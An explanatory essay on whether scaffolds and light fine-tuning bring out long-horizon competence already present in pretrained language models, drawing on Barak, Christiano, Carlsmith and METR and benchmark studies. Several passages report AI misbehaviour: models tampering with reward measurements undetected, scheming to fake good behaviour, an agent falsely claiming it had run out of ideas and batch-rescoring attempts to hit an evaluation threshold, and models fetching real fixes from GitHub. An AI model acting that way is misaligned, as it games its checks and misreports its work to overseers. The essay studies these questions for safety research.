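# Do scaffolding and small agent fine-tunes show that pretrained language models already had long-horizon competence?

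## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well. This training does not require the model to do a job that takes an hour or a week. Yet with fairly small additions, such models carry out tasks of many steps, such as finding a fault in a piece of software, changing the code, running it and correcting their own errors. The addition is sometimes only a program that lets the model use a computer, and sometimes extra training on a few hundred or a few thousand records of another system at work.

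Researchers disagree about what these quick gains show. Text prediction may have already given the model the ability to plan and persist, with the addition merely letting that ability appear, or the addition may have supplied it. The answer matters for AI safety. Some argue that a model will be poor at long tasks, including dangerous ones, if its training only ever scores short stretches of behaviour. That argument is less reassuring if a small addition is enough to bring out long-range skill.

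### The terms, with one bug as the example

Suppose a small Python program adds up a household's spending from its bank statements but counts refunds as purchases. A user reports the fault, and a skilled programmer who has never seen the code might need twenty minutes to fix it. She finds the function that reads the statements, reproduces the wrong total, changes the function and runs the program's tests. The tests show that her change has broken the monthly summary, so she fixes that too.

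A *pretrained model*, or base model, is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given the user's report, it writes something that could plausibly follow such a report on the internet, which may be a correct fix or another user's complaint about the same fault. The model cannot open the file, and it has no particular tendency to attempt the repair.

*Post-training* is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. After post-training, the model answers the report with a proposed fix. Some developers also add a large *mid-training* stage between pretraining and post-training, which may include records of agents at work. This makes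 it harder to tell which of a recent model's abilities came from text prediction alone.

A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the program around the model. It sends the model the bug report and a list of commands it can use. The model writes a command, such as one that prints a file, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold reaches its step limit. If the text grows too long, the scaffold also selects what to keep. The scaffold does not change the model's weights. A model running in a scaffold is called an *agent*.

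A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and what the computer returned. For the refund bug, it might contain fifteen commands, among them the change that broke the monthly summary and the repair that followed. An *agent fine-tune* is supervised training on such trajectories, which usually come from a stronger model. The model still learns to predict the next token, but in text that records an agent doing a job. Unlike scaffolding, this training changes the model's weights.

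An *episode* is the stretch of behaviour over which training scores a model and adjusts it. Its length depends on the training method, not the job. Pretraining scores one predicted token at a time. If a developer instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model to fix the refund bug, and rewards it only when all the tests pass, the whole attempt is one episode.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model repairs half of all faults that take a skilled human twenty minutes, its 50% time horizon is about twenty minutes, even if it finishes each repair in two. The central question in the dispute is whether short episodes during training lead to a short time horizon when the model's performance is measured.

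Much of the evidence about agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Human reviewers checked that the issues were clearly described and the tests were fair. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and it succeeds if the relevant tests pass after its changes.

### Why short training might leave long tasks out of reach

A *capability-limitation argument* is an argument that a given way of training will not produce some dangerous ability. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made points that could support such an argument. They were responding to the fear that an AI system with its own aims could defeat humanity through strategies too intricate for people to follow. They granted that AI would overtake people in software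 engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they did not say that a strategic, long-term AI was impossible. But they doubted that such an AI would have a decisive advantage over people who have capable short-term systems to help them.

They argued that events over years are so unpredictable that extra cleverness soon stops helping, much as extra computation stops improving a weather forecast beyond a certain range. They also made an argument about training, which is the one relevant to language models.

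A system may have to take *H* actions in a row before it learns whether it has succeeded. If each action has a chance *p* of leading into a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *p*)<sup>*H*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as *H* grows. If *p* is 5%, for example, about 60 in 100 attempts get through ten steps, and fewer than one in 100 gets through a hundred. Nearly all long attempts end without a reward to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expected powerful systems to come from training on short-term objectives, of which next-token prediction is the standard case.

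In the discussion under the essay on the web forum LessWrong, Barak, who writes there as boazbarak, argued that a model with 100 billion parameters, or weights, needs roughly 100 billion rounds of training, each of which computes a score and adjusts the model. The score therefore has to be one that a computer can work out from a short, bounded pair of input and output, without waiting for the end of a long interaction. If each round required one hour of real activity, 100 billion rounds would take more than eleven million years, and a million copies working in parallel would still need more than eleven years.

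Barak's count is loose, since developers usually combine the scores of many tokens into a single adjustment. The argument against the long interaction still holds, because it depends only on the number of predictions that training must score, which is in the trillions for large models.

Barak and Edelman thought it far from clear that a model could pick up the missing skill later, on the job. They estimated that a worker takes in about two million tokens a year, while a future AI might be trained on perhaps a trillion. That training would equal half a million years of a worker's reading (the essay has five million, which looks like a slip). They concluded that training would determine many of a system's fundamental abilities, and that later adaptation would change them little. If a small amount of later training cannot give a model a fundamental ability, then a large gain after a small fine-tune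 must draw on abilities that the model already had.

The training argument supports only the modest conclusion that pretraining puts little direct pressure on a model to be good at long interactions. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token in existing text, and its predictions don't change what follows in that text. The model gets no reward for staying with the refund bug until the monthly summary works again.

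Barak and Edelman considered writing software that meets a specification a short-term goal, because one can judge the product once it exists. They considered a strategy for a company's market value over the next decade a long-term one. By that standard, the refund bug and every issue in SWE-bench Verified are short-term tasks. Success at such tasks does not refute their essay, but it is relevant to the more general argument that skill stops at roughly the length of the episodes in training.

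*The Scale Problem in AI*, an earlier post on the same forum, gives a clear version of that general argument. It claims that a model of the world trained on episodes of a fixed length will become accurate about processes that fit within an episode but will struggle with longer ones. Fifteen-second episodes can teach how objects fall and collide, but probably not how people organise in politics. One exception is a long process made of short pieces that a model can chain together, such as a train journey. Text is a more important exception. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, handled questions about long stretches of time rather well. The post's explanation is that GPT-3 learned from human descriptions, which compress years into paragraphs and pick out the factors that matter over those years. The text can therefore cover centuries even if the model's training episodes are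 one token long.

### The reply, and what it concedes

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in the thread under Barak and Edelman's essay. When Barak asked him whether the current way of building AI was almost in direct contradiction to long-term goals, Christiano accepted only a weaker claim.

Christiano replied that systems trained on many short-horizon examples can still learn a great deal about how the world works over longer periods, and that existing language models had visibly done so. For example, a model that predicts the discussion pages of software projects well has to learn that an untested change in March tends to cause trouble in May. Such a model can judge reasonably well which actions lead to which distant effects. He therefore expected that smart systems could be "quickly fine-tuned to pursue long-horizon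 goals", or might come to pursue them without anyone intending it.

Christiano also suggested that most of what people regard as sophisticated long-range behaviour is short-range thinking about a long-range question. The programmer with the refund bug thinks for a minute, tries something, looks at the result and thinks again. Someone who draws up a five-year plan for a company may be doing much the same with a different question. Among the dissenting views, Christiano listed the idea that almost every long task gives plenty of feedback along the way to anyone who knows where to look. The test that fails after two minutes is an example. If that idea is right, few tasks have feedback as sparse as in the formula, which has *H* steps and a single reward.

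Christiano conceded, however, that the difficulty of long-range training is a "headwind" that makes AI systems worse at complex skills that can be judged only over long periods. He left open how much mental work stretches over long periods, and gave as examples forming new concepts, organising information in one's head and slowly developing a deep understanding of an area. He also expected the quick fine-tune to work even if the system had no complex abilities beyond those that help it predict text. His claim that developers can direct a model's existing understanding toward long-term goals with little extra training is narrower than the claim that a pretrained model has every skill a long task needs.

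Another participant asked Barak whether he expected that AIs in, say, 2026 would be unable to operate mostly autonomously for long periods, in diverse environments, in pursuit of goals, and offered to look for a bet. Barak's answer was more about how such a system would work than whether one would exist by then. He predicted that an AI that runs by itself for long periods would consist of pieces that each make progress a human can understand. For example, he expected that a self-driving car would one day cross from New York to Los Angeles by breaking the trip into many small drives, rather than by attempting the whole trip repeatedly with a reward only for reaching Los Angeles.

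The questioner found this very different from a "direct contradiction", and asked whether Barak was ruling out all training on the final result or only a large amount of it. The questioner recalled that two existing systems fell in between: WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions, and OpenAI's Minecraft-playing agent. Both had gone through a long phase of learning without rewards and then a little reinforcement learning on outcomes, by the questioner's recollection. Christiano guessed that such light training would mostly produce systems that take the same small, human-like steps but choose among them better. He did not expect it to produce long plans that no human could break down into sensible steps. He thought longer training on outcomes might produce such plans, though it might take a very large amount of computation.

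The two sides agreed more by the end than at the start. Both pictured long autonomous work as a chain of short, intelligible steps. They had not settled how competent such a chain would be by 2026. Measurements of time horizons now help answer that question.

A later essay, *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023), narrowed the gap further. It compared a pretrained model to a machine that supplies strength while someone else decides what to lift, and named fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting as ways to obtain an agent from it. In his comments, Barak estimated that pretraining accounts for 99.9% of the computation that goes into such a system, with the rest going to a light adapter. If people build agents this way, anyone making a capability-limitation argument about pretraining must also show that no light adapter can supply the missing capability. But the 99.9% figure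 doesn't show that the pretrained model already has long-horizon competence, because the remaining 0.1% of computation could still supply a habit that long tasks require, such as rerunning the tests after every change.

### Competence at long tasks is not the same as long-term goals

Much of the 2022 exchange is about goals, whereas experiments with coding agents are about competence, and a system could have either without the other. Long-horizon competence is the ability to complete a long task successfully. A long-horizon goal is an aim for the far future that influences what a system does now.

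In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to train a model to pursue distant goals. Developers can make the episodes long, so that an action's consequences a month later affect the model's score. Or they can keep the episodes short and score each action by whether it seems likely to serve a distant goal. Long episodes are hardly practical for a goal such as a company's profit over a year, because training would require many year-long trials. With short episodes, assessors can score each week's decisions that same week, but Carlsmith notes that the model may then learn to please the assessors rather than to make the company profitable.

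In Carlsmith's best example of competence without a long-term goal, a person wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but has no idea how. An AI proposes a plan, then suggests each next step as events unfold. Carlsmith stipulates that the AI cares only about the immediate reward for each proposal. If the person can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to propose steps that really do lead to the billion. The AI could therefore help her complete a year-long project she couldn't manage alone, without having any goal beyond its next reward. The example depends heavily on her ability to tell good steps from bad, and Carlsmith lists the worry that nobody can do this for some tasks. He also agrees that people could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous one with long-term goals.

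Barak and Edelman's best argument is also about goals. If a model writes "blah" over and over, the first few repetitions are terrible predictions, but after ten or so, another "blah" is easy to predict and each further one scores well. A system that aimed at the highest total score over a long text might accept the early loss for the later gains. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored each token separately, on text written by humans. This is a fair reason to think that short-episode training does not by itself make a model aim for long-term gains, but not a reason to think that the model would be bad at a long task if someone gave it one.

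Training in short episodes does not guarantee short-term goals, either. Barak and Edelman allowed in a footnote that it could produce long-term goals by accident, though they thought preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals. Carlsmith points out that developers often want a system to consider long-term consequences even when its training is short. For example, a chatbot should refuse to help with a bomb whether it will go off tomorrow or in ten years. Christiano described a way that unwanted long-term goals could arise. A coding system might learn to tamper with the measurements that determine its reward, and its developers might notice only months later. If they label those incidents as bad and train on them, they select for systems that do not tamper, but also for systems that tamper only in ways that nobody will notice even months later. The second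 kind of system has a goal that extends beyond any single task.

Training on longer episodes probably affects both skill and goals. Carlsmith's intuition is that a model trained on month-long episodes would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, which would make a long-term goal somewhat more likely to form. Skill and goals are still easy to distinguish in the evidence from coding agents. A model that repairs more faults after a small fine-tune has become more competent in use, but the result doesn't show whether it has any goal that lasts beyond the repair.

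### Three things that "the competence was latent" can mean

*Elicitation* means using prompting, a scaffold or light training to get a model to show an ability that it has but does not show by default. *Latent competence* is such an ability. The weights already support it, so a small addition is enough to reveal it. People who say that long-horizon competence was latent in a pretrained model may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

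The weakest claim is that the model has plan knowledge, meaning that it knows what plans look like. When asked how to fix the refund bug, it lists the usual steps, from reproducing the bug to running the tests. A good text predictor will almost certainly learn this, since programmers have described the routine in public many times. Plan knowledge can also extend much further ahead than the model can act reliably. In the comments under *The Scale Problem in AI*, the post's author remarks that the period over which a model is accurate and the period over which a planner uses it are mostly independent. For example, a planner can use a model that is reliable for only ten minutes to plan the next ten years.

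A stronger claim is that the model has step choice, meaning that it picks a good next action at any given point in a real attempt. One could test this by stopping a competent programmer halfway, showing the model everything so far and judging what it proposes. Plan knowledge is not enough for step choice. When the monthly summary breaks, the standard routine doesn't cover the problem, so the model has to read the error message and work out that the summary relied on the old, faulty treatment of refunds. Christiano's view of planning as short-range thinking is mainly a claim about step choice, and Carlsmith's AI with the billion-dollar plan is superhuman at it.

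The strongest claim is that the model can complete a long task with nobody to correct it. Every step starts from a situation that the model's earlier steps created, including any mistakes. The model has to remember what it has tried, notice when an approach has failed, undo the damage and recognise when the task is done. The formula from Barak and Edelman's argument about training also applies to performance. If every mistake is fatal, a model that chooses well 99 times in 100 finishes about 82% of twenty-step tasks and about 13% of two-hundred-step tasks. Few mistakes in programming are fatal, so the real figures depend heavily on how well the model detects and repairs its errors. A test of single steps from a competent programmer's session would reveal little about that ability.

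Christiano's "headwind" and the shortage of long episodes that Barak stressed count most against task completion. Neither of them had much reason to deny that a good text predictor could have plan knowledge or fairly good step choice. A scaffold complicates the test of task completion because it can keep notes, rerun the tests after every change and keep the model working while any test fails. A model with good step choice may then finish repairs that it would have lost track of alone. In that case the model and the scaffold completed the task together, and the model's latent competence may have been only in step choice.

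## How much can a scaffold add to an unchanged model?

A scaffold can change only what the model reads before each step and what happens to the text the model writes. Every agent needs some scaffold, so the relevant comparison is between a simple scaffold and a better one. In recent measurements, the difference ranges from undetectable to more than 35 percentage points, depending on the task.

### One turn of the loop

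*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a loop of reasoning and acting that has since become a standard scaffold. For the refund bug, the scaffold sends the model a prompt with the bug report, the available commands and perhaps a worked example. The model writes a thought, for instance that it should find the function that reads the bank statements. It then writes an action, such as a command that searches the files for "refund". The scaffold runs the command, which returns three matching lines. The next prompt repeats the first and adds the thought, the action and the three lines, and the model writes its next thought. In this basic form, the growing text is the model's only memory of the attempt.

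The model chooses each action *a*<sub>t</sub> from a context *c*<sub>t</sub>, which lists all the observations and actions so far. ReAct adds thoughts to the actions the model can choose. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it becomes part of the next context, *c*<sub>t+1</sub>. The model can use thoughts to split a goal into parts, record what it has finished or change a plan that has failed.

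Yao and colleagues tried the loop on PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, without changing its weights. They gave the model only one or two worked examples in a text game called ALFWorld and a simulated online shop called WebShop. It beat systems trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand task instances, by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld and 10 in WebShop. People wrote the worked examples, so some of the planning may have been theirs. The loop helped less on questions that require several Wikipedia articles, where it scored 27.4%, against 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without search. Smaller versions of PaLM did worse with the loop than with simpler prompts, so a model needs some skill before it can use even this scaffold.

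Later scaffolds add memory files, compaction and handoffs to the loop. A memory file lets the model write down what it has learned and read it again after the scaffold has cut the oldest text. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary. In a handoff, the scaffold stops the current agent and starts a new one in the same folder. The new agent gets a summary from its predecessor but not the long record of false starts.

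Other additions improve the choice of the next step. In an advisor call, a model, often the agent's own, suggests a strategy before the agent acts. A scaffold can also request several candidate actions, have a rater compare them and run only the best. If the same model does all of this, the scaffold adds no new knowledge. It uses more computation to find the best step among those the model can already propose, which helps when the model is better at recognising a good step than at producing one.

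### METR's test of a raw base model

In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, published a study that is still useful because it included GPT-4 base, the version of OpenAI's model before any post-training. METR could therefore compare a raw text predictor with later versions of the same model, and the effect of post-training with the effect of scaffolds.

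METR put together 195 moderately easy tasks in twelve families, including programming puzzles, building a small web server, repairing faulty servers and answering questions using a browser. Questions and reasoning problems made up 61% of the set by weight, so it contained less extended work than a typical software job. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs.

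There were four scaffolds. The basic one let the model reason or run Bash and Python commands. The second used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. The third added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. The fourth also generated eight possible actions at every step and ran the one a reward model rated highest. METR made this reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the acting model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, so the strongest scaffold included some newly trained weights.

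In METR's basic scaffold, GPT-4 base succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks with a short demonstration of agent behaviour in its prompt. The post-trained GPT-4 of June 2023 succeeded on 30±6% in the same scaffold. Post-training therefore added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the strongest scaffold. The strongest scaffold raised the post-trained GPT-4's success rate to 38±6%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

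The main caveat is that METR spent only a day or two improving the prompt for GPT-4 base and thought better results were probably possible, which would shrink the gap. METR also included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents of about that strength. However, the eight points from better scaffolding are not an upper limit, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations.

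The result gives some support to both sides of the dispute about latent competence. Barak estimates that pretraining accounts for 99.9% of the computation, which suggests that post-training is a small addition. If a small addition multiplied the success rate by six, the base model probably already had much of what the tasks required. A large jump in completed tasks can also come from a modest improvement at each step. In a twenty-step task where any mistake causes failure, a model that succeeds 5% of the time makes a good choice at about 86% of steps, and one that succeeds 30% of the time does so at about 94%. Post-training would have to remove only a little over half of the bad choices to produce that jump.

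But METR did prompt GPT-4 base for this skill, with instructions and a demonstration, and the model still seldom completed a task in a simple loop, whatever it knew about plans. The experiment can't show whether OpenAI's training added new habits, such as keeping to the command format, or made existing ones more reliable. METR's attempt at prompting was also brief, so its failure is only weak evidence that the model lacked the skill.

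### Coding agents gain little from a better scaffold

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial scaffolds whose elaborate prompts include instructions to keep to-do lists for long tasks. Both companies have optimised them for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested whether they lengthen a model's time horizon compared with the general scaffolds METR normally uses. It compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's Triframe scaffold for GPT-5. Before every step, Triframe makes advisor calls, generates several candidate actions and has several raters compare them.

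METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, and Codex with Triframe, on many randomly redrawn samples of its results. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The transcripts suggest why more structure did not help. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas its tests ran without human input. It adds that GPT-5-Codex, another version of the model, might do better in Codex, though it doubts that the time horizon would more than double, which still leaves room for a sizeable gain.

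Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. OpenCode is a full open-source product, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens its history. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-benchVerified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning with nothing changed also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%. On the 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

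With one model, however, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a long response hit the length limit. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. The clearest general difference between scaffolds was cost, which varied by a factor of three to four for one model but by less than 10% for some others.

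Other evidence points to larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites a 15-point difference for another model on SWE-bench Verified. But Liu and Han point out that ten runs of one unchanged setup can differ by up to six points, and that most published comparisons use single runs. They also cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gap that reflects the faulty connection more than the scaffold's design. Web access can also distort results. Liu and Han discarded their early runs, which had internet access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They then cut off the network.

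Even if some of the larger gaps are real, current coding models need little more than a working loop and a command line to show most of their skill at repairing software. This is good evidence that the skill is in their weights, but not that pretraining put it there, because all of them have had extensive further training.

### Where a scaffold changes a great deal

The largest recent gap between scaffolds is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The agent must learn by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 98.6% in another. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The best scores at any setting were 62.7%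 and 99.9%.

The Standard harness, which had the lower scores, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. Neither harness includes instructions on how to play. The Provider Adapter harness also cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting, presumably because the model did not have to repeat earlier reasoning.

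OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same effect.

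OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning in the conversation. The better scaffold therefore restored the conditions the model was trained under, while the other removed them. ARC Prize now reports both scores, because a shared minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other scaffold shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The gap between the scores shows how badly a scaffold can hide a skill, but pretraining alone may contribute little to a skill that depends on this kind of training.

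Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, also found large differences. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace compared a ReAct loop with two scaffolds that plan separately. In the first, a planner, an actor and a rater take turns. In the second, the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh prompt. Five models made three attempts at each of 139 questions. On the 86 harder questions, they answered the following percentages of their completed attempts correctly:

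| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 53 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 75 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 85 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The gap is largest for Opus, and Starace puts it at 28 points with slightly different exclusions. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but this was wrong for the Claude models on the harder questions. The ReAct agents had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so the 28 points combine the effects of the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Opus's scores with them differed by only about three points, but Haiku's differed by 28 and Gemini's by 11, and those two models did better with different scaffolds. Starace had also switched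 off the models' private reasoning to control costs, so a separate planning step may have replaced reasoning they would normally do themselves.

A scaffold can also affect how long a model keeps trying. In a June 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would like. It could learn the judge's taste only by requesting scores, up to a set limit. By default, the higher the limit was, the smaller the share of the available scores it used. Adding both a prompt with general advice and handoffs to fresh agents roughly doubled the final score at every limit.

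Demanding more effort worked badly. When the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas or reached its limit, with more than half the budget left on average. When the scaffold held back the final evaluation until the agent had spent 95% of the budget, the agent rescored old attempts in large batches to reach that threshold. A fresh start with a summary led to much more real exploration. However, the prompt told the model that near-perfect scores were possible, which users may not be able to tell it in practice. For GPT-5.5, that information alone tripled the score at one budget.

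These cases help explain why scaffolds have such small effects on software repair. A coding agent can reread the project's files if it forgets something and run tests to check whether a change worked, so memory aids and raters add less. The puzzle games have no project files to reread, and the poem task has no test to show that the work is done. Coding agents also don't usually fail by giving up early. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed attempt used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one, so a scaffold that makes the agent continue would not rescue many of those attempts.

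*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments that changed one part of a scaffold at a time. Managing the history mattered most when the model could read only a small amount of text at once. Planning helped models that abandoned tasks too early. Ready-made tools helped models that were weak at using a command line, while stronger models did better with the command line alone.

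An unsuitable scaffold can also lower a model's score. On a *LongHarness Bench* (2026) task that involves finding an unusual memo in a long text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% without a scaffold, 100% in mini-SWE-agent and 10% in OpenCode.

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. In *LongHarness Bench*, the best scaffold added 38.5 points for a weak model and 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that a complex scaffold's advantage on issue repair shrinks as models improve, and suggests that training on such tasks may have made the better models less dependent on the scaffold. On ProgramBench, a benchmark of more open-ended software work, only the newest models benefited consistently from the complex scaffold. A scaffold probably adds little when a model can nearly do the task alone or is too weak to use the help. If so, the largest gains would move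 to harder tasks as models improve.

### Are large gains still undiscovered?

Researchers use the term "overhang" for abilities that a model has but nobody has yet brought out. In a debate after the release of GPT-5, some argued that the overhang is large and that people consistently underestimate it. They said that people discovered most of GPT-3's abilities only after OpenAI released it, and that companies now put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the existing one, so each new model arrives before anyone has fully explored the last. They expected people to be much better at using today's models in three years, just as people are now better at using the models of three years ago. On this view, a critic's failure to name an undiscovered ability today is little evidence against a large overhang. It would also follow that safety policies that set limits on dangerous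 abilities react too late, because a model could be well past a limit before a test shows it.

Sceptics replied that the overhang has probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because large-scale reinforcement learning now does much of the elicitation. They asked for examples of useful tasks that current models fail at but could do with a general scaffold. In their experience, models fail at difficult bugs because they reason badly about unfamiliar code, and a prompt that gets around this often contains a lot of human thought about the particular task. They also cited METR's 2024 study, in which OpenAI's post-training achieved far more than METR's work on scaffolds. One estimate was that spending heavily on inference compute might give current models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at a much higher cost.

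The sceptics conceded that models may be considerably under-elicited on messy tasks whose results are hard to check, such as running a small business, because developers have put less training and scaffold work into such tasks than into coding. To limit the uncertainty, one sceptic proposed the cautious assumption that a model could do as well on messy tasks as it already does on the tasks it trained on. The other side also worried that elicitation methods may gradually stop working on more advanced systems without any clear sign of failure.

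For coding, the evidence since then favours the sceptics. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 performed almost as well in a year-old version of Claude Code as in the current one, with results within one task of each other on the 45 hard tasks. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who found no significant gain for a fixed model across 35 successive releases of one scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a strong example for the other side, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled after OpenAI changed two settings. The poem experiment also supports that side. Large gains from scaffolds therefore seem most likely on unfamiliar tasks with a long history to remember or no clear end, and a low score on such a task is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

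One participant in the debate suggested a more direct test, which is to see whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with the best possible elicitation, match current ones. Liu and Han's check with the old version of Claude Code did the reverse, putting a new model in an old scaffold. If old models in new scaffolds caught up on many kinds of task, that would show there was a large overhang when those models came out.

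## Does the plan come from the model or from the scaffold?

Suppose a scaffold handles the refund bug by sending the model five prompts in a fixed order: find the function that reads the statements, write a script that reproduces the wrong total, change the function, rerun the script, and repair anything that broke. If the model answers each prompt well, it fixes the program. But the person who built the scaffold chose the steps, ordered them and set up the check. The run is therefore good evidence of step choice, but it does little to show that the model could have come up with those five steps itself, or noticed if this bug had needed a sixth.

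This objection applies to any success where a person wrote the prompt or the program with the task in mind. It applies even to the ReAct results, although the loop itself contained no plan.

### What the examples in ReAct's prompt supplied

ALFWorld, the text game in which ReAct did so well, has six kinds of household chore: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, and cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object. For each new chore, Yao and colleagues put two solved chores of the same kind in the prompt. When the task was to put a soap bottle on the toilet, the prompt showed how to put a spray bottle on the toilet, with helpful reasoning written out.

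Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changed one feature of these prompts at a time. They ran the two GPT-3.5 models on 134 chores and the other two models on 60. The models completed the following percentages of chores:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
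| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start of each example | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced with empty encouragement | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| One example from another kind of chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another kind of chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models did better with the thoughts gathered at the start than with thoughts and actions alternating, although the alternation was supposed to be the source of ReAct's strength. They also did about as well, or better, when the thoughts in the examples contained only advice such as "take a deep breath". Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but this is too strong for Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models in the standard setup, which lost nearly half its successes when the thoughts were empty.

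The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the plan coming from the model. Without an example of the right kind of chore, every model almost completely failed. Part of this may be because the examples also taught the models how to word their commands, and an example of examining an object need not show how to put one down. But a further test makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put two objects somewhere after reading examples with one object, even though this required no new commands, only the same routine twice.

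However, one matching example out of two was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The models could often find the relevant plan among irrelevant ones, but someone had to include it in the prompt. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the study, added the WebShop shopping task and more models, including GPT-4o, and came to the same conclusion.

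Neither version retested PaLM-540B, the model used in the original ReAct experiments, but it is natural to infer that its plans also came from the examples. That inference makes ReAct's early success in ALFWorld weak evidence of latent planning skill.

### Models that propose and programs that check

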